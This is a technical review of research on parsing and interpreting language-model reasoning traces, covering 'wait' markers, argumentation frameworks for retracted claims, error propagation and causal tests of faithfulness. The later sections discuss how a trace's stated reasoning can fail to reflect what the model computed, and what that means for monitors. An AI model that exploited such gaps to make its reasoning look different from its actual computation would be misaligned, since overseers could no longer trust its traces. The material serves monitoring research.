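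However, these averages mix easy and hard problems, so "wait" may mainly indicate difficulty, as a low TRACE score may.

### Evidence that they don't

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that sentences starting with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" were about equally common before and after a model had settled on an answer. This suggests that these words don't reliably show that a model is still making up its mind. The study covered three open-weight models and counted a sentence if such a word was among its first three. To find the point where a model settled, the researchers cut traces short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. "Let's" was slightly more common before that point in two of the models, but no word showed a consistent difference in all three.

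The later markers rarely led to a different answer, but this is partly true by definition, because the point of commitment comes after any "wait" that changes the answer. The similar frequencies are more informative because the method doesn't guarantee them. They mean that a monitor can't tell from the word alone whether the model has already committed to an answer.

Other researchers have stopped models from using the words at all. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words, including "wait", "but", "however" and "maybe", by making their probability almost zero whenever the model chose its next token. The table shows accuracy on two years of the AIME competition, with and without the ban:

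| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in trace length, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |

Each competition has 30 problems, and the models generally attempted each one five times, so a change of 2 points is only three answers out of 150. These differences could easily be noise. By contrast, a prompt intended to make QwQ-32B skip its reasoning lowered its AIME 2024 score to 46.7%, so the model needed much of its reasoning to score well, but not those 17 words.

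Two other studies report similar results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making eight similar words less likely saved about 1,000 tokens per response with little loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that suppressing reflections that merely confirm earlier content shortened traces and lowered accuracy only slightly.

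Removing the words can lower accuracy, though. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, the ban reduced one small model's accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5%. Kou and colleagues also cite a study in which suppressing such words lowered accuracy.

### How both can be true

Lee and colleagues grouped comments by meaning, so "Wait, that works" and "Wait, that's wrong" are opposites in their study. Scalena and colleagues counted only the opening words, which makes the two comments identical in theirs. A whole sentence can therefore be informative about a step even if its first word isn't.

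The studies also differ in that Lee and colleagues compared markers with whether a step was correct, while Scalena and colleagues compared them with whether the final answer was still open. Suppose the check in the pens trace had gone "8/12 is 0.75. Wait, it's about 0.67, and so is 2/3." Here "wait" is good evidence of an error in the check, but it isn't evidence that the answer might change, because the model has already settled on £8 and keeps that answer.

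Hwang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They looked for the point in a trace where the probability of the correct answer rose most sharply. Before that point, "wait" usually introduced a new idea or an attempt to revise, which they call "rethink". After it, "wait" usually introduced another check of a decision already made, which they call "recall". A parser therefore needs to look at what follows the word to tell the two uses apart.

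The experiments that remove words test whether a model needs a particular word to reason well. A model can check its work without saying "wait". In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B still noticed and discarded a false solution to an equation under the ban. Wang and Peng (2026), in *Aha-Flow Distillation*, separated the wording from the reasoning more directly by having a language model rewrite traces. It was told to replace "wait" and "hmm" with phrases such as "I'm checking" or "I'm correcting myself", and to keep every calculation, dead end and correction in its original order. If the rewriting model followed the instructions, a parser that searched for "wait" would find no revisions in the new traces, although all of them would still be there.

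Writing "wait" may well make a model more likely to revise, but this remains unclear. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after correct steps and let the model continue. According to a language model judge, OLMo 3 revised the step more often after "Wait," than after "Next,". The difference was 6.7 percentage points in the base model and 15.3 after reinforcement learning. But on a sample of these continuations, the judge agreed poorly with people (a kappa of 0.3). A second method, which looked for changed numbers, found no effect, but its detector was also unreliable.

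### What a parser can infer

A marker is a reason to look for a link to an earlier step, but it doesn't show what kind of link it is. Suppose that a model has just written "So 4 × 2 = £8". In Lee and colleagues' scheme, the next sentence could have any of these links to it:

| Next sentence | Link to the £8 |
|---|---|
| "Wait, 4 × 2 is 9." | Attack |
| "Wait, is that right?" | Uncertain |
| "Wait, I should check the price per pen." | Verify |
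| "Wait, yes, that looks right." | Positive |

The first sentence is wrong but still counts as an attack, because the label describes how the statements are related, not which of them is true. "But" could replace "wait" in the first three sentences. In human text, "but" usually signals a contrast or concession, which fits the first sentence but not the third. A parser trained on news would therefore probably mislabel a plan to check something as an objection.

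A better method is to use the marker as a cue to compare the new sentence with earlier steps, and to choose the label from their content. The parser also has to look for contradictions where there is no marker. Otherwise it will miss revisions by models that rarely use these words, and those models will seem to correct themselves less often than they do.

Calibrating a marker for a particular model could make it more useful to a monitor. The developer would run the injected-error test on that model with its usual prompts and sampling settings. The settings matter because OLMo 3's final checkpoint wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at one setting and 77 times at another. The developer could then calculate the probability that a marked step is wrong from the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how often the model makes mistakes. At the rates measured for OLMo 3 after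 reinforcement learning, that probability is 24% if one step in ten is wrong and 55% if three in ten are. The same word therefore deserves more attention on hard problems, where errors are more common. Because the test covers only arithmetic, the developer would also need some hand-checked traces containing the model's own mistakes, including bad plans and misread questions.

Nobody has yet shown that a calibrated monitor works better than one that always interprets "wait" the same way. Kou and colleagues planned to compare the two approaches but didn't run the comparison. Outsiders could run the test on open-weight models, since it requires control over the text that the model continues. Only the developer could run it on models with hidden traces.

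## Retractions, assumptions and errors: which claims a trace relies on

In the pens trace, the model writes that 12 divided by 3 is 3 and later that it is 4. It also gives two prices, £6 and £8. A model can't delete the claims it abandons, so they stay in the trace alongside its conclusions. The links between steps help an analyst tell them apart.

### Tracing back from the answer

The simplest method starts at the final answer and follows the links backwards. "The answer is £8" in (7) comes from the calculation in (5), which uses the division in (4) and the £2 price in the question. The check in (6), which also uses the result in (5), leads to (7) as well. The search should not follow the link from (2) to (4), because it only records that (4) corrects (2). The answer therefore depends on (4) and (5), with some confirmation from (6), and not on (2) or (3).

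An analyst who followed every link, whatever its label, would also reach (2) and conclude that the answer relies on an incorrect division. The method therefore needs labels that separate premises from corrections.

Tracing an answer back to the claims it relies on can also show that those claims are not enough to support it. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models follow a stated rule for interpreting "not" in small logic programs, and compares their answers with the claims in their traces. For one kind of question, the right answer follows only from the fact that the program has no consistent interpretation. Two open-weight models, Qwen and Llama 3, gave 48 correct answers to such questions, but only one of the 48 traces contained the necessary reasoning. Nearly all the correct answers from frontier models were properly supported.

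The method finds only the claims that the answer depends on. Suppose the trace also included the claim that 24 pens cost £16. The answer doesn't depend on this, so the search would leave it out, as it does the £6, even though the model never withdrew the £16 claim. Finding every claim that the model hasn't withdrawn by the end of a trace takes a different method.

### Which claims still stand

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced abstract argumentation in 1995 as a way to decide which of several conflicting arguments to accept. It ignores what the arguments say. A framework consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The pens trace contains three:

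- A: 12 divided by 3 is 3, so the pens cost £6.
- B: 12 divided by 3 is 4.
- C: 12 divided by 3 is 4, so the pens cost £8.

Suppose B attacks A, because B corrects A's premise, and A and C attack each other, because the pens can't cost both £6 and £8.

A set of arguments defends an argument if, for each of its attackers, some member of the set attacks that attacker. The grounded extension starts with the empty set and repeatedly collects whatever the current set defends:

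E₀ = ∅

Eₖ₊₁ = all the arguments that Eₖ defends

The procedure ends when a round changes nothing. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) describes the result as the unavoidable conclusions of a framework. For the pens, it takes three rounds:

| Round | Accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Nothing attacks B, so it needs no defence |
| 2 | B, C | Only A attacks C, and B attacks A |
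| 3 | B, C | A can't join, because nothing attacks B |

B and C stand, so the trace ends up asserting the £8 and not the £6.

This result depends on B attacking A without A attacking B. But "12 divided by 3 is 3" and "12 divided by 3 is 4" contradict each other, so the case that A attacks B is just as good. If the analyst adds that attack, every argument has an attacker, so the first round accepts none. That leaves no accepted argument to defend any other, and no argument stands. A alone and B with C are then both coherent positions, and the framework gives no reason to prefer either. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which uses grounded extensions to resolve conflicts between norms, warns that mutual attacks and loops can lead to undesired behaviour.

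The analyst therefore has to add a rule that an attack counts only if it runs from a later statement to an earlier one, so that later corrections take precedence. B and C then both attack A and nothing attacks them, so the procedure accepts both in the first round. Attacks cannot form loops because they all run backwards through the text, so the procedure settles every argument by accepting either the argument or something that attacks it.

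Formal argumentation can already express such rules. ASPIC+, a widely used system for building arguments from premises and rules, lets its user rank arguments. An argument defeats one it contradicts only if it isn't ranked below it (*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, 2026). Ranking later statements above earlier ones gives the rule needed for the pens trace.

The rule also works for doubts that a model raises and then dismisses. Suppose a trace contains "12 divided by 3 is 4. Wait, it's 5. No, 5 × 3 is 15." The third sentence attacks the second, and the second attacks the first. The first round accepts the third sentence, which then defends the first, so the rule restores the original answer of 4 even though the model never repeated it.

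To decide which statement is later, the rule should compare the positions of the two statements that conflict, not the positions of the conclusions that depend on them. If the pens trace had ended "The answer is £6", going back to the result in (3), that argument would be the last in the text. But it would still depend on the division in (2), which the model had already corrected in (4), so the rule should compare (2) with (4).

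A model can also replace a correct step with a wrong one, and the rule will then accept the wrong one. This suits an analyst who wants to know what the trace asserts, but it doesn't help in judging whether the trace is correct. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) describes a method for judging correctness that compares several traces for the same question and has a verifier settle the points on which they disagree. The model then stops using each refuted claim as a premise and recomputes only the steps that the claim affected.

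### Attack links that run the other way

In Dung's frameworks, an attack runs from the attacker to its target. Lee and colleagues' attack links run the other way, from the mistake to its correction, here from (2) to (4) and from (3) to (5). A program that loaded these links unchanged would treat A as attacking B and C, with nothing attacking A. The grounded extension would then contain only A, and the program would report that the trace concludes £6. It would make the same mistake with every correction, and its output would look normal.

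Reversing the links solves the problem. It also makes every attack run from a later unit to an earlier one, which builds in the rule that later corrections override earlier claims.

### Uses outside reasoning traces

Nobody appears to have published work that applies grounded extensions to the reasoning traces of language models. The closest work applies them to other material, such as *ArgRE* (2026), which uses them to decide which requirements to keep when several AI agents negotiate a system's design.

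Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, apply these frameworks to the evidence behind a model's decision. Their program retrieves passages relevant to a factual question, finds the pairs that contradict each other, and scores each passage for credibility. In each pair, the more credible passage attacks the less credible one, which rules out loops, as the order of statements does in a trace. The model then receives all the passages, their scores and a list of those in the grounded extension.

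One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but according to the article's text, vomiting had torn the oesophagus. The text scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. Given this information, the model corrected its answer from yes to no.

The overall benefit was small. On a set of questions with conflicting sources, the model answered 78.2% correctly with the passages alone and 80.3% with the scores and the list of accepted passages. With the list but not the scores, it answered only 76.7% correctly. In 73% of these questions the grounded extension included every passage, so the list gave the model no information about which passages to trust.

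*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing retraction. Its program follows a conversation and records which earlier claims each claim depends on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. A new statement passes the check only if everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, is still active or resolved. A revised claim always loses that status, so later statements override the ones they revise by design, and the program never has to compute an extension.

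The program can also list everything that a retraction affects. Following the links to the end found the complete list in all 64 test cases, while looking only one link ahead found it in 13. But these tests supplied the correct dependencies, and extracting them from conversation is harder. In a scripted discussion between engineers, the program had to recognise turns that changed a claim's status or introduced a new possibility. The best model labelled only half of these turns completely correctly, although all the models tested are now old.

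Computer scientists have studied the formal side of this problem since the 1970s. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) notes that truth-maintenance systems, which record the justification for each belief, settled how a retraction should affect other beliefs when the justifications are correct. For a reasoning trace, the difficulty is getting the justifications right.

### Assumptions and proof by contradiction

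Models also write false statements deliberately. Suppose that a model wants to rule out the £6:

> Suppose 12 pens cost £6. Then 3 pens cost £1.50. But according to the question, 3 pens cost £2. So 12 pens don't cost £6.

The second sentence is false, but the reasoning is sound. A checker that tested only whether each sentence is true would flag that sentence as an error.

Retraction also works differently here. The model gives up its assumption at the end, so a program might withdraw everything that depends on it. That would correctly remove the £1.50, but it would also remove the last sentence, the conditional claim that if 12 pens cost £6, then 3 pens cost £1.50. The model has just proved that claim, which still holds without the assumption. Logicians say that the proof discharges the assumption. A program therefore has to identify which steps an assumption covers and where its scope ends.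 Lee and colleagues' scheme labels the assumption but has no label for the end of its scope.

A search of the 1,260 annotated traces for assumptions that a later step refutes found 161 proofs by contradiction. It also found 2,514 places where one assumption leads to another, usually because the model is trying several cases in turn. Together, the two patterns cover 41.9% of the assumptions in the traces. The counts depend on links assigned by a program, which may have missed some proofs because a refutation can come long after the assumption.

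Many of the remaining assumptions probably matter more to someone monitoring a model. In one example from the annotation guidelines, "Assuming the C-H stretching wavenumber in methane is around 3000 cm⁻¹", the model uses an uncertain figure and may never return to it. Tracing back from the answer would show whether it depends on such a figure.

### Corrections soon after a mistake

Models sometimes check a step shortly after writing it, which Lee and colleagues call local verification, and sometimes check the whole solution after reaching an answer. In one chemistry trace, the model calculates the mass of part of a molecule as 16 + 13 = 31, recalculates it as 16 + 29 = 45, and uses the new figure to choose its answer. Local verification happened 19.1 times per trace on average, compared with 6.1 times for checks of the answer. But the 19.1 includes plans to check a step and later steps that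 agree with an earlier one, so corrections are less common.

When a later step contradicted or corrected an earlier one, a judging model rated 64% of the earlier steps and 84% of the later ones as correct. The later steps also contributed more often to a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%). This suggests that the later statement is usually better, as well as being the one kept in the trace.

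If 64% of the earlier steps and 84% of the later ones are correct, both steps must be correct in at least 48% of the pairs, yet two contradictory statements can't both be true. In some pairs, the steps may rest on different assumptions, so that each is valid in its own case. In others, the program may have drawn an attack link where there was no conflict, or the judge may have missed an error. The improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

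### What becomes of errors

In the pens trace, (2) is a direct error because nothing before it is wrong. The multiplication in (3) is correct, but it uses the wrong number from (2), so (3) is a propagated error. Lee and colleagues' judging model used this distinction, which they took from the work on premise links described earlier.

They then checked whether the links led from each error to an answer. On average, 79.6% of the errors in reasoning models' traces were unused, 6.0% contributed to an answer that was nevertheless right, and 14.4% carried through to a wrong answer. The table gives the figures for each model on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

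| Model and questions | Errors | Unused | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B, AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B, GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |

The headline averages give each row equal weight, although 95% of the errors come from the science questions. Weighting each error equally instead gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%.

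Errors were much more damaging in the two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Of their 1,126 errors, 44% were unused and 42% led to a wrong answer. These models write shorter traces with less backtracking, so they have fewer chances to abandon a mistake. In a reasoning model's trace, an error is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. A developer who generated several such traces and discarded every one with an error would lose many with correct answers.

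*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors early in a trace typically carry through to the end. This does not contradict the finding above, because the paper covers only traces with wrong answers (601 of them), where a serious error is likely to have reached the end, and because the model had very little training on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning.

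### How far to trust these figures

The most obvious reason to doubt the 79.6% figure is that automatic annotators miss many links, which can make an error look unused. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 of the unused errors by hand and found that a missing link explained three. In 12 cases the model had switched to another approach, in ten it had corrected the error locally, and in three it had rejected an assumption. The other two were irrelevant facts.

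With a sample of 30, the true share of mistakes could be from about 2% to 27%. Even at 27%, about 58% of all errors would be unused. The choice of annotator also made little difference on DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, where the unused share was 89.3% with the Gemini models and 89.7% with GPT-5.1.

The figures for the other two categories are much less reliable. With the Gemini models as annotators, 3.7% of the errors in those traces contributed to a right answer and 7.0% to a wrong one. With GPT-5.1 as the annotator, the order reversed, with 9.2% contributing to a right answer and 1.1% to a wrong one.

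About a fifth of the reported errors that the researchers checked were false alarms by the judge, which adds to this problem. If the judge wrongly flags a correct step on the way to a correct answer, the step counts as a harmless error. False alarms are common enough that they could account for the whole 6.0%.

Lee and colleagues also describe unused errors inconsistently, in one place as errors with no connection to the final answer and in another as errors that don't reach any conclusion. Their scheme labels the £6 in (3) a conclusion because the model puts it forward as an answer. The error in (2) is therefore unused by the first definition, but by the second it counts as leading to a wrong answer. If they applied the second, some of the 14.4% are errors that the model later corrected.

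The result also needs a comparison with correct steps, because a long trace contains many steps, right and wrong, that don't contribute to the answer. In the corrections described above, 84% of the later steps were correct, but only 20% of the later steps contributed to a correct final answer. Errors may be unused largely because most steps are. A step with no link to the answer may still have influenced what the model wrote, and the next section examines this possibility.

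### Claims that a program can check

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) study logic puzzles with known solutions, so a program can check a trace's claims without a judging model. Their main example is Tents, in which the player places tents beside trees on a grid so that no two tents touch and each row and column has the required number. The program compares claims about a cell's contents, such as that there is a tent in row 3, column 4, with the solution, and claims about the rules or clues with the puzzle itself.

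GPT-5.2 extracts the claims with help from pattern-matching software. For each claim, the smaller GPT-5-mini then looks for earlier claims that imply it and links them to it. If GPT-5-mini finds none, it treats the claim as stated without support. The claims and links form a directed acyclic graph, which leaves out the plans and comments that Lee and colleagues include.

The program doesn't check claims about a partly filled grid, such as "this row still needs one tent", because their truth depends on what the model has placed so far. On average, these made up less than 15% of the claims for every model and grid size. The program also doesn't count a false assumption as an error if the trace explicitly refutes it. The links are still the least reliable part because they come from a language model. Researchers checked 200 of its inferences by hand, each a claim with its premises, and found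 75.5% fully correct. Most of the others were missing a premise.

These graphs suggest that even correct claims often go unused, at least in the Tents puzzle. In a sample of 35 successful traces, about 90% of the claims that the program checked were correct, but only 43% of all claims led to the solution, so at least roughly half of the correct claims went unused. Traces in which a larger share of claims led to the solution also tended to have more accurate claims (correlation 0.58). This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that errors tend to lie off the path to the answer.

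### Reasoning-flow efficiency

Two traces of similar length can solve the same puzzle, one directly and the other with detours. Berdoz and colleagues tried to measure this difference with a single number. They divide one unit of "logical mass" equally among the claims that have no premises. The mass then moves along the links, splitting equally wherever a claim has several outgoing links, until it reaches claims that have none.

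Adding up the mass that passes through each claim, and dividing by the total for all claims, gives each claim a share p. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p log p

It is high when many claims carry similar shares and low when a few carry most of the mass. Efficiency is then

η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C*| is the smallest number of claims that can state the solution. Suppose that a graph has 16 claims, the solution takes four, and H is 3 bits. With logarithms to base 2, efficiency is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or 0.5. An entropy of 3 bits is what an even spread over eight claims would give. If the mass were spread evenly over all 16 claims, efficiency would be 0, and if it were spread evenly over just four, efficiency would be 1.

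"Efficiency" is a slightly misleading name. The table applies the formula to three invented graphs of 16 claims, four of which state the solution. Every claim in them leads to the solution or is part of it:

| Arrangement | H (bits) | η |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 claims in a single chain | 4.00 | 0 |
| 12 observations, with three leading to each solution claim | 3.79 | 0.10 |
| 12 observations leading to one solution claim, which leads to the next, and so on | 3.04 | 0.48 |

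The single chain scores 0 although it contains no detours, because the same mass passes through every claim. The measure gives higher scores to reasoning in which many observations converge on a few claims, and a direct argument doesn't necessarily have that structure.

Berdoz and colleagues compared efficiency with other properties of 85 successful Tents traces from Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, three open-weight models that newer ones have since overtaken:

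| Property | Correlation with efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims leading to the solution | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.66 |
| Share of checked claims that are correct | 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| How deep in the graph the first error comes | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.50 |
| Restatements per claim | 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.50 |
| Number of claims | −0.33 | −0.48 to −0.14 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |

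More efficient traces thus tend to have more accurate claims and to go wrong later, if at all. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 85 traces include repeated attempts at the same puzzles. The correlation with accuracy is also less clear within individual models. It is 0.46 for Qwen3, 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for Kimi, and only the Qwen3 figure is statistically significant.

Berdoz and colleagues emphasise that efficiency is unrelated to length, so it measures something that a token count does not. But although the overall correlation is near zero, it varies between models. Longer traces were less efficient for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, with a correlation of about −0.40 for each, and slightly more efficient for Kimi, at 0.18.

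Length also predicts accuracy better than efficiency does. The share of correct claims has a correlation of −0.58 with the number of tokens and −0.67 with the number of claims. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since hard puzzles produce longer traces and more errors. Grid size doesn't fully explain it, because the correlation with tokens is still between −0.32 and −0.77 among puzzles of the same size, though those puzzles can also differ in difficulty. Someone looking for unreliable traces could start with the longest ones.

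Comparing efficiency between studies would need care, because the result can depend heavily on which claims are included. Efficiency averaged between 0.82 and 0.95 for the three models when the researchers included claims taken directly from the submitted solution, but about 0.15 for all three when they left those claims out.

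## Whether the structure of the text matches what the model computed

In step (5) of the pens trace, the model writes "So 4 × 2 = £8". The "so" presents the division in (4) as the reason for the £8, and any careful annotator would link the two steps. But the link doesn't show what led the model to write £8. It may have read the 4 in (4) and doubled it, or it may have worked out the price while processing the question, in which case it would have reached £8 even without (4).

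A researcher could test whether the model used the number in (4) by changing (4) to "12 divided by 3 is 5" and letting the model continue. If the model then writes £10, it used that number. If it still writes £8, the answer probably came from somewhere else, although a model that noticed the false division and ignored it would also write £8.

The reason stated in a trace for a step may not be what caused the model to write that step. Even a parser that made no mistakes would identify only the stated reason. Researchers have several ways to investigate the cause, and these don't all measure the same thing.

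### Hiding a sentence from the model

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens as it chooses the next one. Bogdan and colleagues blocked this mechanism for one sentence at a time. They first recorded the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token throughout a finished trace. Then they hid sentence i from everything after it, recalculated the probabilities, and measured how much the predictions for a later sentence j had changed:

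score(i → j) = average, over the tokens in j, of log KL between the predictions with and without i

Sullivan and Koller used KL divergence to measure language drift. The wording of the trace stays the same, so the score is meant to capture the direct effect of sentence i on sentence j, without effects that pass through the sentences in between.

In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. Later it converted the number to decimal, got 19 binary digits instead, noticed the discrepancy, and explained that leading zeros don't count. The scores linked the model's decision to recheck the 20 with the sentence where it noted the discrepancy, about 30 sentences later, and with the final explanation. They also linked the decimal value with the later check of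 that value. A human annotator would probably have drawn similar links, but the researchers chose this single trace as an illustration.

In a larger comparison, Lee and colleagues calculated these scores for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and science problems, then tested how well high scores predicted the links in their own text graphs. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the few steps just before it.

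They conclude that causal dependencies between steps don't match the structure of the text. To rule out annotation errors, they inspected 30 pairs that had extremely high scores but no link in the graph. The annotation had missed a link in seven of these. In the other 23, the two steps were either unconnected or connected only through other steps. An indirect connection is weak evidence of a mismatch, though, because the text still presents one step as depending on the other.

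The result could also mean that the causal score mostly measures distance, because a sentence's exact wording depends heavily on the sentences just before it, even when its reasoning doesn't. The score can also miss real dependencies. If a researcher hides (4), the model can still use the question to divide 12 by 3, so its predictions for (5) may hardly change, even if it normally relies on (4). Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises when a step has more than one sufficient cause. They also acknowledge that hiding a sentence puts the model in a situation unlike any in its training.

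A second method replaces a sentence and records which later sentences still appear. Its results had an average correlation with the scores of 0.20 over 20 traces, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This is some evidence that the scores measure a real effect, but it is too weak to make them a standard for judging text links. A score dominated by distance would predict text links poorly even if every trace were faithful. A fairer test would compare linked and unlinked pairs of sentences that are the same distance apart.

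### Resampling from each step

Du and colleagues measured importance without hiding or altering anything. They define a step's importance as the change it makes to the model's chance of reaching the same final answer:

importance of step t = P(same answer | question and steps 1 to t) − P(same answer | question and steps 1 to t − 1)

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage. They estimated each probability by having the model continue the trace 50 times from that point and counting how often it reached the original answer.

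An estimate from 50 continuations has a standard error of about 7 points when the true probability is 50%, so comparing neighbouring steps one pair at a time would produce many false alarms in a long trace. Du and colleagues instead treated the probabilities as a series of flat stretches separated by jumps. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with its long reasoning mode off, and the share was even lower with that mode on.

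The two similar self-checks mentioned at the start come from a geometry problem. The model wonders whether it made an error in setting up the problem in the check that had no effect. In the check that raised its chance from about 52% to about 94%, it wonders whether the error is in the coordinates of point A, and finds a wrong sign there. Du and colleagues say that the difference is not visible in the text. This is slightly exaggerated, because the second check is about a specific place to look, but a reader would have to redo the geometry to learn that the suspicion was right.

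Language models had trouble finding the consequential steps by reading the traces. Du and colleagues trained judges on traces whose steps had known importance, and the table shows how these judges did on two sets of problems. Average precision measures how well a judge ranks the steps by importance, and random guessing would score about 0.02. The ceilings allow for noise in the estimates of importance.

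| Measure | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision among the top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.72 | 0.08–0.29 |
| Ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.72 |

The best judge without training was far worse, at about a ninth of the ceiling on one set and a sixth on the other. Larger models did better when prompted, but size made little difference after training. This suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps mattered, at least in correct solutions. The better results for wrong answers may be partly due to a shortcut, since the consequential step in those responses is often the one where the model states its answer, which is easy to recognise.

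A step can have low importance in this sense even if the answer depends on it, so these results don't show that the links in a text graph are wrong. Once the model has written (4), it will almost certainly reach £8, so (5) has an importance close to zero, but the answer in (7) may still depend on (5). Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions. A strong model will calculate a necessary part of the expression in nearly every continuation, so writing that part down doesn't change the model's chance of success.

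Du and colleagues also found that with Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode switched on, 61% of responses were likely to succeed from the first step onwards, up from 24% with it off. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But every continuation still included the rest of the reasoning. A good student is likely to get a long division right but still has to work through it, and the model may likewise have needed the remaining steps.

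### When the model settles on an answer

Scalena and colleagues asked when a model could have stopped reasoning. Each time they cut a trace short and forced an answer, they recorded that answer and the model's confidence in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest single rise in confidence.

If the model had to answer after (3) in the pens trace, it would probably say £6. The researchers would call that a mid-guess if the model was confident. After (5) it would say £8, so the check in (6) would come after the boundary.

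The rise was usually abrupt. For GPT-oss-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. On average, Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the dataset, and GPT-oss-20B after 43–68%. These figures cover only traces in which reasoning made a clear difference, because the researchers dropped problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

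Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-oss-20B's traces on AIME 2025 problems and checked whether the model still gave its original answer:

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% kept the answer | 95% kept the answer |
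| 50% | 27% kept the answer | 72% kept the answer |

The comparison is biased towards their conclusion because the two conditions differ in more than where the numbers were changed. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no intact reasoning to use. When they changed numbers after the boundary, they left the earlier reasoning intact. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the model evidently still uses this part of the trace. The later text may normally have little effect because it agrees with what came before, and a check that had found an error might have changed the answer.

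Scalena and colleagues note that their method measures only the answer a model gives when forced to stop, and that the later steps may have other uses, such as calibrating the model's confidence. They also trained a small classifier to detect the boundary from the model's internal state, and ended the reasoning there. On one set of mathematics problems, this saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. A more cautious setting saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

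Forced answers and resampling can give quite different results about which sentences in a trace matter. In the binary digits problem, the turning point was sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue from there, its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply. When they forced an immediate answer, the sentence seemed unimportant, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. Across their traces, calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of uncertainty had the largest effect on full continuations. When a model "decided" on its answer therefore depends on whether it could keep reasoning.

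### Decorative steps

In Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, the unit of interest is again the single step, but the method is to change its numbers slightly. After each change, the model has to answer immediately. The researchers compare its probability of giving the original answer with and without the change, once with the earlier steps intact (N, for necessity) and once with the numbers in those steps also changed (S, for sufficiency). The True-Thinking Score combines the two:

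score = ½ × (|N| + |S|)

Suppose the researchers test (4) in the pens trace. With (1) to (3) intact, the probability of £8 might be 0.9 after the original (4) and 0.3 after "12 divided by 3 is 5", so N is 0.6. With the earlier numbers changed, the two probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3, so S is 0.4. The score is then 0.5. The second comparison matters because changing a number may not affect the model's answer when the correct number follows from the surrounding text.

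Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many of the low-scoring steps were calculations, and some were self-checks. In one example, the researchers changed the numbers before a correct check, and despite the check, the model gave a wrong answer based on the changed numbers.

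This is good evidence that models sometimes write self-checks they don't use, but the percentages probably overstate how much of a trace is unused. Forcing an answer right after a step lowers the scores of early steps in long solutions. When the model is still far from the answer, its probability of giving that answer is close to zero whether or not the step is correct, even if everything later builds on it. The average score rose towards the end of traces, which fits this explanation. A low score can also mean that the model detected the error in the changed number and relied on something else.

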